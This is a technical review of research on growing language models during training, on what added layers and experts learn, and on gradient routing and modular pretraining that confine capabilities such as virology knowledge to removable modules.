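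*InfiX-V1* also reports that the finished model has about eight times the "intelligence per compute" of the next best model in the comparison. This measure combines average benchmark scores with training compute. A 20% saving is only a factor of 1.25, so most of the advantage probably comes from something other than the growth-law effect, such as better data.

Slowing gains are also a poor test of whether a model is too small, because gains slow even when developers choose a suitable model size for each amount of compute. Under the from-scratch law, going from 1 to 2 petaflop/s-days lowers the loss by 0.098, but going from 2 to 3 lowers it by only 0.056. Only a comparison of copies with and without the addition, at equal compute, could show that size was limiting a model.

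### Gains from depth and width

InfiX AI ran this kind of comparison on a model with 16 billion parameters. Increasing its depth from 27 layers to 43 raised its average score on 11 benchmarks by 4.8 points at equal compute. In another branch from the same checkpoint, increasing the number of experts per layer from 64 to 72 and the number used per token from six to eight raised the average by 0.7 points.

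The individual scores, from models trained on 160 billion tokens, give some idea of what each kind of growth is good for. The deeper model used more compute per token, so the table makes it look somewhat better than it is.

| Benchmark | No growth | 43 layers | 72 experts, 8 active | 128 experts, 12 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 36.2 | 50.1 | 39.3 | 37.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 17.7 | 22.6 | 20.7 | 18.9 |
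| MMLU (exam questions) | 51.2 | 57.4 | 49.5 | 52.3 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 59.6 | 59.7 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| Average of all 11 | 41.5 | 48.0 | 42.8 | 42.9 |

InfiX AI expects added layers to improve reasoning and added experts to improve knowledge. The results fit the first expectation fairly well, since adding layers raised the mathematics score by 13.9 points and the trivia score by only 0.1. If this held for other models, a record of added layers would give an auditor a reason to test reasoning first. These results don't support the second expectation, since even doubling the number of experts did not improve the trivia score.

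It may have been too early to tell. When InfiX AI added experts without changing how many the router picked, the loss fell further with 128 experts than with 80, but the benefit took longer to appear. Picking more experts per token lowered the loss at once, though each additional expert helped less. A developer who tested a model soon after adding experts could therefore find almost no improvement. By the time the benefit appeared, the model would have trained on much more text, which might have produced the same gains without the new experts.

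### Growing a model that has already converged

Developers often have smaller trained models that they no longer need. In *Beyond Sunk Costs*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models could be reused by growing them. They trained a 17-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 600 billion tokens, using about 13 times the compute usually considered optimal for its size. They then doubled its layers from 28 to 56, bringing it to 35 billion parameters, and trained it on another 300 billion tokens. Finally, they doubled its experts from 96 to 192 per layer, bringing it to 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 100 billion more tokens.

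Average accuracy on a set of standard tests rose from 58.6% to 62.0% and then to 64.2%. Training the 17-billion-parameter model for longer without growing it, using the same total compute, would have raised accuracy to 61.2%, so nearly half of the improvement came from extra training alone. An auditor who compared only the first and last checkpoints would have attributed the whole improvement to growth.

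Wang, Ding and colleagues also report that growing the model gave 10.6% higher accuracy than training a large model from scratch. Both models received the same additional compute, but the comparison excludes the compute used to train the original model. In a smaller experiment that counted all the compute, growth matched or slightly beat training from scratch unless it came so late that little of the budget remained. They recommend using at least as much compute after growth as before it, to within an order of magnitude. Growth is therefore most attractive to a developer who already has the smaller model.

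They found that interposition worked better than stacking for a converged model. In a trained model, the weights tend to get larger from the early layers to the later ones. Stacking puts a copy of the first layer, with its small weights, directly after the last layer. In one of their models, the resulting drop in weight size was about ten times the usual difference between neighbouring layers. Interposition avoids this drop, but its advantage appeared only after the model had trained on roughly 20 tokens per active parameter. InfiX AI saw no clear benefit from interposition and chose stacking, partly because interposition would have disrupted the model's regular pattern of two attention types. The logged position of a new layer may therefore reflect the model's layout and how long it has trained, rather than a missing capability.

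In tests of added experts, putting a little noise in the copied experts raised accuracy by about one percentage point but barely changed the loss. Experts with random starting weights did much worse than copies. A growth record containing only each addition's effect on the loss would not have shown the benefit of the noise.

Companies also reuse weights in production models. Upstage started Solar Open 2 from the compatible parts of Solar Open 1's weights and then trained it on about 12 trillion tokens, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). A record that began with the new model's training would leave out whatever its predecessor had already learned.

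### Starting with almost no layers

In *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, Bu (2025) starts with a model that has one transformer layer or none, trains it at that size for 80% of the run, and then grows it to full depth in a single step. In the largest experiment, the model grew from about 0.15 billion parameters to 7 billion, with 60 layers. Its final loss was within 0.2% of that of a model trained at full size throughout.

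The compute for each training step is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the average size over the run shows the saving:

0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 7 = 1.52 billion parameters

That is 22% of 7 billion, a saving of nearly 80%.

A model with no transformer layers can learn which tokens tend to follow which, but it cannot combine information from different tokens. Any capability that depends on context must therefore arise in the last fifth of training, after the only growth step. The growth record would correctly show that these capabilities came after layers were added, but it would not help an auditor tell them apart.

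Adding the new layers sharply raises the loss, which could mean that the earlier training was wasted. To check, Bu trained a full-size model from scratch for only the last fifth of the steps. It did significantly worse than the grown model, so the earlier training had helped.

Bu decides in advance when to grow the model, without measuring whether it is short of capacity. Two short pilot runs, one grown and one at full size, show how many training steps the grown model needs to catch up with the full-size one. The developer then grows the real model early enough to leave that many steps before the learning rate starts to fall. In the largest run, the model was grown at step 480,000 of 600,000.

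Growing in two stages, such as from no layers to 2 and then to 12, brought no further benefit. Bu also found that adding layers made entirely of zeros leaves the outputs unchanged but can block learning. Copied or random layers learn well but disturb the outputs. A developer who uses them loses the clean before-and-after test that function-preserving additions allow.

### When starting from a smaller model stops helping

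Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, looked for the point at which growing a trained model is no better than training a new one from scratch. They widened the layers of ordinary language models, not mixture-of-experts models, to reach sizes of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Their method shrinks the trained weights to 40% of their values, pads them with zeros to fill the larger layers and adds noise. This changes the model's outputs, but it worked better in language models than Net2Net, a well-known method that preserves them.

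The benefit depended on the growth factor, which is the size of the enlarged model divided by the size of the original. Above some factor, the enlarged model did no better than one trained from scratch, even though the comparison ignored the compute used to train the small model. Mallik and colleagues suggest that the inherited weights become too small a part of the model to help, and may even hinder it. Doubling the model's size was the most reliable choice. The benefit was largest when the enlarged model trained on no more than 20 tokens per parameter, and their fitted curves predict that a model trained from scratch eventually does better.

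These limits are hard to reconcile with Bu's success in enlarging a model nearly fiftyfold. The difference may come from adding layers instead of widening them, but neither study tested the other's method. InfiX-V1 trained on about 64 tokens per parameter over the whole run, or more than 900 per active parameter, while Mallik and colleagues tested budgets of 10 to 30. InfiX AI used different kinds of growth steps, so the same limit may not apply. Still, the saving it measured in short experiments could have shrunk or disappeared over such a long run.

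### Learning rates and hardware

A learning rate that suits a small model may be wrong for a larger one, and repeated tuning could use up the compute that growth saves. One solution is maximal update parametrisation (μP), which adjusts the learning rate and starting weights to the size of the layers. Mallik and colleagues found that reusing the small model's settings unchanged worked less well as the growth factor rose, whereas settings adjusted by μP stayed close to the best they could find. Bu used μP to keep the same learning rate before and after growth.

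The learning-rate schedule also limits how late a model can grow. Bu's language models could grow as late as 80% of the way through training and still catch up with a full-size model if the learning rate stayed constant until near the end. If the rate fell gradually throughout, growing at the halfway point was too late. So if a rule detected a real shortage of capacity late in training, adding layers might no longer be worthwhile.

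Large additions suit the hardware better than small ones. Developers spread experts over many chips and try to give each chip the same amount of work, because the slowest chip holds up the rest. With 288 experts on 32 chips, for example, each chip stores nine, and a single extra expert would leave one chip with ten. Most of InfiX-V1's layers also follow a repeating pattern of four, in which three layers attend only to the last 512 tokens and the fourth attends to the whole text. Adding one layer at a time would break this pattern.

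Memory is another constraint. Shravan (2026), in *Reversible Foundations*, describes growing a language model from 1.78 billion parameters to about 119 billion on a single machine with eight graphics processors. To save memory, the model recalculates its layers' intermediate results instead of storing them. At the largest size, Shravan stored the experts' weights in compressed form and trained 2.26 billion add-on parameters, because training more than 100 billion directly would not have fit in memory.

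Some of the growth steps broke something that the rest of training relied on, even though the checkpoint or the loss looked plausible. A normal-looking loss is therefore not enough to show that an addition worked as intended. Shravan also notes that some of the claims rest on session records that nobody saved to durable storage, so a growth record has to be kept deliberately.

### Data that changes with size

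Developers often change the training data at the same time as they grow a model, which is the most serious obstacle to working out what the growth caused. InfiX AI does this on purpose, bringing in more specialised and knowledge-rich text when it adds experts, and harder mathematics and code when it adds layers. If mathematics scores rise after layers are added, the cause could be the layers, the new data or the combination.

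Suppose growth alone would raise a mathematics score by 2 points, new data alone by 5, and both together by 12. Growth then adds 2 points with the old data and 7 with the new, so its contribution depends on the data. To measure these effects, a developer would have to train four branches from the same checkpoint: one with neither change, one with growth only, one with new data only, and one with both. InfiX AI published no such test for its four growth steps, and running one on a 209-billion-parameter model would be very expensive.

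InfiX AI also shifts the data mixture gradually over many training steps, which raised average scores by about half a point in a test on a 16-billion-parameter model. An auditor therefore could not separate the effect of the data change from that of growth by looking for a second jump in the scores. During the run, the developers also switched to a different training algorithm, increased the amount of text in each batch, and started limiting extreme signals in some experts after the loss spiked. A log that covered only growth steps would omit all of these possible causes.

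Shravan also moved to harder material as the model grew, and reserved part of every batch for data that the automatic selection system would otherwise have neglected, including code and text in Indian languages. Shravan attributes the model's abilities in those areas to the reserved data and measures them by loss on separate validation sets for each domain. These losses, like a breakdown of TINY's shortfall by topic, could help an auditor decide what to test, but they would not show whether the model had to grow to improve.

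Bu's experiments largely avoid this problem, because the model trains on one dataset with the same settings before and after growth. But they measure success by loss, so they do not show which capabilities the new layers made possible.

### The size and timing of growth steps

The networks in *ROOTS* grew in 100 steps. The language models grew in far fewer, and most of the steps were enormous:

| Run | Growth steps | Parameters added per step | What determined the timing |
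|---|---|---|---|
| *InfiX-V1* | 4 | None in steps 1 and 4; not stated for steps 2 and 3 | Slowing gains, with no stated threshold |
| Wang, Ding and colleagues | 2 | 18 billion, then 35 billion | Fixed numbers of tokens |
| Bu, largest model | 1 | About 6.8 billion | Fixed at 80% of training |
| Shravan | 3 | About 3 billion, 4 billion and 110 billion | The end of each training stage |
| Cao and colleagues, larger model | 1 | 3.5 billion | After the original training |
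| Mallik and colleagues, when doubling | 1 | As many as the model already had | Before the larger model's training |

In the final design of InfiX-V1, each expert has about 17 million parameters and 41 layers contain experts, so adding one expert to each of those layers would add roughly 0.7 billion parameters. The four growth steps divide the 13.36 trillion training tokens into five periods averaging 2.7 trillion tokens each. A model could gain many capabilities within one period without a new entry in its growth record.

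InfiX-V1 is the only one of these models that might have grown on demand, and the evidence for that is the developer's description of its policy. Wang, Ding and colleagues chose their token counts without testing for a shortage of capacity, and Bu's pilot runs measure how quickly a larger model catches up, not whether the smaller one has reached its limit. None of the three procedures includes a check that could have rejected an addition. The algorithm for brain-wave networks had such a check and rejected additions at many of its growth opportunities. Large runs have therefore shown that growth can save compute, but they have barely tested whether a growth rule can detect when a language model needs more capacity.

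Developers also have little reason to take smaller steps. Bu got no benefit from extra stages, new experts need a long time to become useful, and small additions fit awkwardly on the hardware. The limit that Mallik and colleagues found would favor smaller steps, but they could still be large. A developer who never more than doubled a model's size would need eight steps to grow it from 1 billion to 209 billion parameters, and the last step would add at least 81 billion.

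## What the added layers and units turn out to do

Few studies have looked inside grown networks to find out what the added parts do. The most detailed comparison, *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025), found that grown language models were better at some kinds of reasoning than ordinary ones of the same final size. But growing had changed how the whole network computes, so the improvement can't be traced to any one added layer.

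### Copying the middle layers

Kapl and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters (24 layers) and 360 million parameters (32 layers). The grown versions started with four layers and gained four at a time, using one of two methods. MIDAS, which comes from *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (2024), divides the model into blocks of four layers and inserts a copy of the middle block directly after the original. If the number of blocks is even, it copies the earlier of the two nearest the middle. LIDAS, which Kapl and colleagues introduced, copies the middle four layers even if they cross a block boundary. An eight-layer model therefore grows as follows, with the copies in bold:

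- MIDAS: 1-2-3-4-**1-2-3-4**-5-6-7-8
- LIDAS: 1-2-3-4-5-6-**3-4-5-6**-7-8

The copies start out identical to the originals, and then all the layers continue training. Layers were added on a preset schedule. The larger model had four layers for about 8,100 training steps, reached its full 24 after about 121,400, and stopped training at 200,000. This took about 22% fewer calculations than training the ordinary model, and on that basis Kapl and colleagues describe the training as 1.29 times as fast.

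| Model with 1.7 billion parameters | Validation loss | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% |

The reasoning primitives are short artificial tasks, such as continuing a repeated list of words or giving the value of o after reading "o=23, k=3, t=13". The ordinary model also has 24 layers, so extra capacity cannot explain the difference in scores.

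The size of the benefit depended on the text used at the end of training. When Kapl and colleagues finished training on mathematical text instead, the ordinary model reached 23.3% on the word problems and LIDAS 24.6%, narrowing the gap from 4.8 points to 1.3. LIDAS was still ten points ahead on the reasoning primitives. Results for the smaller models were less consistent. MIDAS scored lower than the ordinary model on the primitives in one run (28.2% against 30.1%) and higher in a second run with a different seed (34.1% against 29.9%). Kapl and colleagues did not repeat the larger runs.

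### Where the grown models do their work

Each layer of a transformer adds something to a signal that passes through the whole model. To see how far a prediction has developed at a given layer, Kapl and colleagues used a tuned lens, a small adapter that converts the signal at that layer into the form the output stage uses. On one of the variable tasks, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, so the last six layers added almost nothing. In both grown models, accuracy kept improving up to layer 24.

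They also calculated a depth score, which is the average position of a model's layers, weighted by how much each layer affects predictions for later text. To measure that effect, they deleted one layer's contribution to the early part of a text, recorded how much the model's predictions for the rest changed, and repeated this for every layer. In a four-layer model, changes of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would give a depth score of 2.0, and four equal changes would give 2.5. The larger grown models scored higher than the ordinary one on both sets of questions tested, which covered mathematics and combining several facts. Among the smaller models, the grown ones clearly scored higher on the mathematics questions, but only MIDAS did on the questions that require combining facts. Skipping late layers also did more damage to the grown models.

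Other tests changed the order of the layers. Some swapped two groups of layers, such as 9–12 and 13–16, while keeping the order within each group. The ordinary model got worse quickly as the groups became larger, while the grown models lost relatively little from swapping middle groups of up to four layers. With middle groups of eight, the ordinary model fell to chance and the grown models stayed above chance. Reversing four consecutive layers hurt the grown models much more than swapping groups did, especially if the four layers spanned two blocks.

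These results suggest that each block works as a unit and that its layers' roles repeat from block to block. In the middle blocks, the attention part contributes least in the first layer and most in the last. Skipping the second layer usually disrupts the third layer most, and the third layer uses the output of almost every earlier layer directly. Kapl and colleagues found similar cycles with blocks of three and eight layers, which suggests the growing method produces them. The blocks' weights also stayed similar to each other, while in the ordinary model the similarity was close to zero. *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* had already found that stacked layers remain very similar at the end of training, which makes the model resemble one that runs the same layers several times in a loop.

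This makes a record of where layers were added much less informative. The last growth step in the 24-layer models inserted a copy of layers 9–12 as layers 13–16. The originals and the copies started from the same weights and trained together, so there is no reason to expect later learning to occur mainly in the copies. An auditor who examined only layers 13–16 could miss half of a repeated computation.

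It is also uncertain whether greater use of late layers caused the better reasoning. Kapl and colleagues also tried LN-Scaling, which shrinks the signals entering deeper layers and is meant to make those layers more useful. At 1.7 billion parameters, it lowered the depth score, yet the model got 44.4% on the reasoning primitives, more than with MIDAS. But the model did worse on the word problems than the ordinary model.

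### Computation that needs several layers

Switching off a layer also removes whatever later layers do with its output. Suppose one layer adds 2 to a signal and the next adds 4, but would add only 1 if the first were off. Switching off the first layer lowers the total by 5, and switching off the second lowers it by 4. These losses sum to 9, although the two layers together add only 6, because both losses include the 3 that the second layer adds only when the first is on.

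*Functional Depth Is Learned* (Kim and Lim, 2026) isolates the part of the layers' effect that comes from combining them. For two layers, this joint part is the result with both on, minus the result with each one on alone, plus the result with neither on. If those results are 6, 2, 1 and 0, the joint part is 6 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 3. For larger groups, Kim and Lim also subtract any effect already due to smaller groups within them. They applied this method to groups of two to six neighbouring layers in seven ordinary language models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters.

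In every model and for every group size, the joint part became larger during training, relative to what the last layer in the group added to the signal. Deleting it also hurt the models' predictions more than deleting a random change of the same size in all 35 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. In one model with 6.9 billion parameters, deleting the part that needs three layers together multiplied perplexity by 809, while the random deletion only doubled it. Kim and Lim did not study grown models, but any grown transformer could have the same kind of dependence between layers. If switching off an added layer eliminates a capability, an auditor can conclude that the capability needs that layer, but not that it is stored there.

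### Whether copied experts specialise

Experts are more promising for attribution because each one processes only some of the tokens. *Sparse Upcycling* (2022) converted ordinary models into mixtures of experts by copying their feed-forward layers into every expert. The hypothesis was that the copies would diverge as the router sent them different tokens.

Later work found that routing alone may not be enough to make the copied experts specialise. In *Drop-Upcycling* (2025), under one common load-balancing method, the router always picked the same two copies in every layer, and most of the others did little or nothing. When the researchers reset half of each expert's inner neurons to random values, some experts specialised in Japanese text, English text or code. *Marco-MoE* (2026) uses the same partial reset to help its experts specialise. *Router Upcycling* (2025) used several routers instead,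 which made the experts' outputs only about 2 to 4% less similar in some layers.

Near-copies may also need help to diverge. When Shravan expanded 20 experts to 460, each original became 23 variants with half of their inner neurons reset. At first, the router also chose experts partly at random, so that the variants would get enough training to become different.

*Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains* (2026) measured how closely training moved a biomedical and a legal expert in the same direction. On a scale where 100% means the same direction and 0% means unrelated directions, plain copies scored 37%. This fell below 1% when text from each domain could train only that domain's expert. In that case a person decides in advance where the new learning should go, as when developers train a module on labelled data.

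*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) points out that experts may learn similar functions even if the router sends them different tokens. It therefore measures how much the loss rises when a single expert is switched off. Repeating the training data 32 times made this rise 2.3 times as large in models with 128 experts, but only 1.1 times as large in models with 16. How much an expert specialises can therefore depend on the data as well as on how the developer added the expert. If two experts can do the same job, switching off either one may change little, so an auditor who tests them one at a time might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

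Park and Park (2025), in *How Many Experts Are Enough?*, build an ablation test into a growth rule called MASS:

1. Look for an expert whose gradients have been rising for some time.
2. Check whether its latest gradient is almost perpendicular to its weights, which Park and Park interpret as a sign that it needs to take on a new role.
3. If so, copy the expert. The copy receives the full weight update, and the original receives only the part that points along its existing weights.
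4. After the next addition, switch off this copy temporarily. Remove it for good if the loss does not rise.

A growth record could therefore list a measured effect for each surviving expert. Park and Park tested the rule on an artificial language in which each symbol stands for an entity with a property. The model ended up with 12.4 experts on average and did about as well as the best fixed-size models, which gained less from additional experts beyond about 15. It also used clearly different experts for different entities and properties, which an ordinary mixture of experts barely did.

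Some of that separation was built in, because a penalty pushed each copy's routing away from the original's. The check for a new role is also easy to pass. It requires the cosine between gradient and weights to be within 0.001 of zero, but in a layer with a million weights, a random direction would pass about two thirds of the time. The rule can add experts only during the first tenth of training, so it would give no information about capabilities that appear later.

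### Neurons in cascade-correlation networks

Cascade-correlation networks should be easier to study, because a neuron's response to a given example stays fixed once the algorithm has added that neuron. The response can still be complicated, because it depends on all the earlier neurons. *Automated Architecture Design for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) cites a 1991 suggestion that putting all the new neurons in one layer would work just as well. Each neuron would then depend only on the original inputs, which would make its role easier to study.

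In the 1990s, Shultz and Elman examined such networks in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*. They calculated each neuron's contribution to the output by multiplying its activity by its output weight, then adjusting the sign so that a positive number meant a push towards the right answer. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the main patterns in how a set of numbers varies together.

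One task was to add two numbers and compare the sum with a third. The network could do the addition without an added neuron, and needed one mainly to distinguish equal from unequal answers. A role this clear would help an auditor. In a version of "exclusive or" with 100 examples, however, the added neurons had "an interactive and distributed role", and no neuron was responsible for a single group of examples.

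Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane, in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, got clearer results by keeping information about the size of the weights. Three of the six neurons added to one "exclusive or" network shared the main job of separating positive from negative answers. Networks trained on the same task differed in their weights and number of neurons but represented the same main distinctions. An auditor could therefore identify what such networks had learned more reliably than which neurons represented it.

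The choice of analysis also affected what researchers found. On the two-spirals problem, Shultz and colleagues found two patterns of contributions that together separated all but 22 of the 194 points. The network classified every point correctly, so other patterns must have separated the rest. Earlier analyses rescaled all the contributions to vary by the same amount and found no clear separation between the spirals. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) uses a newer form of contribution analysis and also finds that small combinations of hidden units account for the outputs.

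Neurons share tasks because training reduces the total error and doesn't reward a neuron for having a single purpose. Suppose neuron A responds to the combined amount of chemistry and French in a text, while neuron B responds only to French. A later neuron can detect chemistry by subtracting B from A. If an auditor switched off B, the network would mistake French texts for chemistry, even though B does not respond to chemistry. Cascade-correlation can encourage such mixtures because it chooses the candidate neuron that best tracks all the remaining error, whatever the source.

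### Freezing old weights or letting them move

Freezing a neuron's input weights does not confine a capability to that neuron. In the earlier "exclusive or" example, the algorithm added a neuron that is on only when both inputs are 1, then retrained the output weights. The targets are 0, 1, 1 and 0. The table shows what happens if an auditor switches off the neuron or restores the output weights from before the addition.

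| Older output weights | New neuron | Outputs | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Absent | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 of 4 |
| Retrained | On | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 4 of 4 |
| Retrained | Off | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 3 of 4 |
| Original | On | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 | 0 of 4 |

Switching off the new neuron makes only one answer wrong, so ablation alone would suggest that the neuron played no part in three quarters of the improvement. Restoring the older weights makes all four answers wrong, even with the new neuron in place. The ability requires both the new neuron and the changes to the older weights. A developer could run the same comparison on a larger network, using checkpoints from before and after a growth step.

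Freezing the older output weights too would guarantee that all new learning happened in the added part. But then a single added on-off neuron could not solve the task, because it could only leave the output at 0.5 or shift it to one other value, and the task needs both 0 and 1. Making it clearer where learning happened can therefore require a larger network or a less accurate one. Bochkov's language model, in which most of the older layers stayed frozen, did worse than the same design trained all at once, though freezing may not have been the only reason.

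Letting the old weights move avoids this restriction but makes attribution harder. Wang, Ding and colleagues added layers to one copy of a checkpoint and experts to another, trained both on the same data, and compared how the inherited weights changed. The similarity between the two sets of changes was 0.63 after 2,000 steps and 0.42 after 20,000, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. This suggests that the type of addition influences what the old weights learn. However, the researchers did not compare two copies grown in the same way, so some of the difference could be ordinary variation between runs.

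### Combinations and rare inputs

Inspection works best when an auditor already knows which capability to look for. With a suitable test, the auditor can find out whether the finished model needs an added part, whether another part can replace it and whether the older weights also had to change. But auditors cannot check every combination. InfiX-V1 has about 11,800 experts, which form roughly 70 million pairs. Kim and Lim's exact method needs 64 partial runs for each group of six layers, and they examined only neighbouring layers.

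The results also depend on the text researchers use. Kim and Lim worked with Wikipedia articles, and Kapl and colleagues used 20 school mathematics problems to compare early predictions with final ones. A layer that mattered only for a rare skill could appear to do nothing in both tests.

Inspecting a finished model also doesn't show when changes occurred during training. Kapl and colleagues could show that blocks had taken on repeating roles, but could not show which growth step started the pattern or when the reasoning scores began to rise. Shultz and Elman suggested applying their analysis at several points during learning to trace how a network develops.

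## Training a module to hold one named capability

A capability is difficult to find in a finished network because training can spread it over old and new parts. Several groups instead choose a capability in advance and control which weights can learn from the relevant data. The log entry for a module could then list a capability rather than a gradient.

### Routing gradients to a chosen place

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, changed the part of training that works out how to adjust each weight. Ordinary training passes gradients backwards through the network, so a neuron v gets its gradient from every neuron u that it feeds into. Gradient routing multiplies each contribution by a number α, which depends on the training example:

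gradient at v = Σᵤ α(v, u) × (gradient at u) × (effect of v on u)

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If two neurons contribute 0.6 and 0.4 to the gradient at v, and the developer sets α to 1 for the first and 0 for the second, the gradient at v is 0.6 instead of 1.0. The network still uses both connections to make its prediction, but it learns through only one. A developer can keep virology out of one region of a network by setting α to 0 there whenever the training text is about virology.

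In one test, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redrew them. Cloud and colleagues routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other 16. A separate network that saw only the second half could redraw 5 to 9, but drew almost the same thing for every digit from 0 to 4. Without this routing, even a network trained only on 0 to 4 normally produces an encoding from which 5 to 9 can also be redrawn.

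In a language model, Cloud and colleagues routed the gradients for the word "California" to a single number in the model's internal signal. After training, the words most closely aligned with that number included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. They call this absorption. Once a region has useful features, the network also uses them on related examples, which leaves less error for other regions to learn from. Absorption lets a module collect related material that nobody labelled, but the module's name may then understate what it contains.

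Their virology test shows why a single ablation can mislead. They routed 20 words and word pieces, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology papers and by 1.94 on general web text. The larger increase on virology that they were looking for appeared only after they trained the model a little on general text. Even after further training on two virology papers, the loss on virology was 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for general text.

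### A shared core with small modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed this idea into gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Their aim was to let a company offer a model with virology knowledge to approved researchers and the same model without it to everyone else. In every layer, a large core block sits beside several small modules, one for each named capability:

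output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. GRAM has no learned router. The label on the training data determines which modules are on during training, and the developer chooses which are on afterwards.

| Training text | Active parts | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General | Core, sometimes with one random module | All active parts |
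| Virology | Core and virology module | The module always, the core only some of the time |
| Unlabelled | Core and all modules | All parts |

Turning on a random module for some of the general text trains the core to work with or without the modules. Letting some virology text update the core improves learning but weakens the separation.

Losses on different subjects are hard to compare, so Roland and colleagues convert them into a compute ratio. They first fit a curve to the loss of an ordinary model of the same size during training:

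L(s) = A(s + s₀)^−b

Here s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and b are fitted constants. They then use the curve to find when the ordinary model reached the same loss as the model they are testing. If the ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps and reaches a loss of 2.5 at step 40,000, a GRAM model that finishes with that loss has a compute ratio of 0.4. A GRAM model with a ratio of 1 matches the finished ordinary model, and one with a higher ratio does better.

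### Tests on children's stories

The first experiment used two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline, each had their own module in a model with about 26 million parameters. The main comparison was with data filtering, which trains a separate model for each version on data without the unwanted topics. Data filtering is the standard to match because a model can't learn from text it never processed.

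The table shows average compute ratios. For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned each model on a few stories from the removed topics to see how much of the removed capability came back. Each adapter is a small set of weights for one topic, added to a frozen model trained only on the other 44 topics. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be uncertain about the removed topics.

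| Method | Core topics | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratio of 0.77 on removed topics is close to the 0.78 that filtering gave. Both ratios stay well above zero because most of any children's story is ordinary language, which a model can learn from other topics. An auditor who switches off a module should therefore compare the result with a model that never trained on the topic, rather than expect the score to fall to zero.

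In one example, a story begins with a boy waking to a strange whirring noise outside. The model continued it with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with the boy seeing tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off.

A developer who wants a clear boundary for auditors has to accept a somewhat worse model. When text on the four topics never updated the core, the ratios were 0.90 on core topics, 0.88 on retained topics and 0.69 on removed ones. When it always updated the core, they were 0.97, 1.04 and 0.89.

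### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The next test used a model with 800 million parameters and about 16 billion tokens of web pages, computer code and scientific papers. The four named subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each had only 40 million tokens of training text and a module of about 49 million parameters.

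GRAM came close to matching data filtering on both retained and removed subjects. It produced five versions of the model in one training run, while filtering needed five runs. When Roland and colleagues gradually turned up the virology module, the compute ratio on virology rose steadily to about 0.98, and the ratio on general text stayed close to 1. This pattern is stronger evidence of a link between module and subject than a single on-off comparison. Virology results stayed about the same when all four modules were on, so the modules also worked together.

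To check that a subject was really missing, researchers fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens of it, making up to 200 passes through the text and keeping the best result. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, but MaxEnt lost most of its effect. Half a million tokens is only 1.3% of the original training text on each subject, so an attacker with more data could probably recover more of the missing knowledge.

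GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between models with and without a subject widened as the models got larger. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which they can get from any text, while larger ones learn more that is specific to the subject. They trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes.

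The 5-billion-parameter model did unexpectedly well on retained virology because of a change in the training code. Developers often add up gradients from several small batches before updating the weights. In the smaller models, this had apparently let gradients from general text leak into the modules' updates. In a test on a 200-million-parameter model, keeping the gradients separate raised GRAM's ratio on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11. An auditor would therefore have to check the code as well as the stated rule for what each module learns from.

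### When some of the data has no label

Filtering can remove only the text that someone has identified. Roland and colleagues tested this weakness in models with 400 million parameters by hiding half of the labels. With all four modules off, GRAM's ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. They attribute this lower ratio to absorption. GRAM was slightly worse on general text (0.96 against 0.99).

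*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) measured absorption more directly. Its method, selective gradient masking, reserves a few neurons and one attention head in each layer for the target subject. Text labelled as on-target updates only the reserved parts. Text labelled as off-target passes through the network with those parts switched off, and unlabelled text updates the whole network. The original version of gradient routing blocks gradients on their way to earlier layers, which disrupts learning there. Selective gradient masking calculates all the gradients normally and then discards the unwanted updates.

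The researchers trained models on English and Spanish stories, aiming to confine knowledge of Spanish to the reserved parts, and left some of the Spanish unlabelled. To measure leakage, they calculated how much Spanish text an ordinary model would need to learn as much Spanish as the unreserved parts had. In one run, the unreserved parts learned as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Spanish text also produced much stronger gradients in the reserved parts than English text did, even with no masking.

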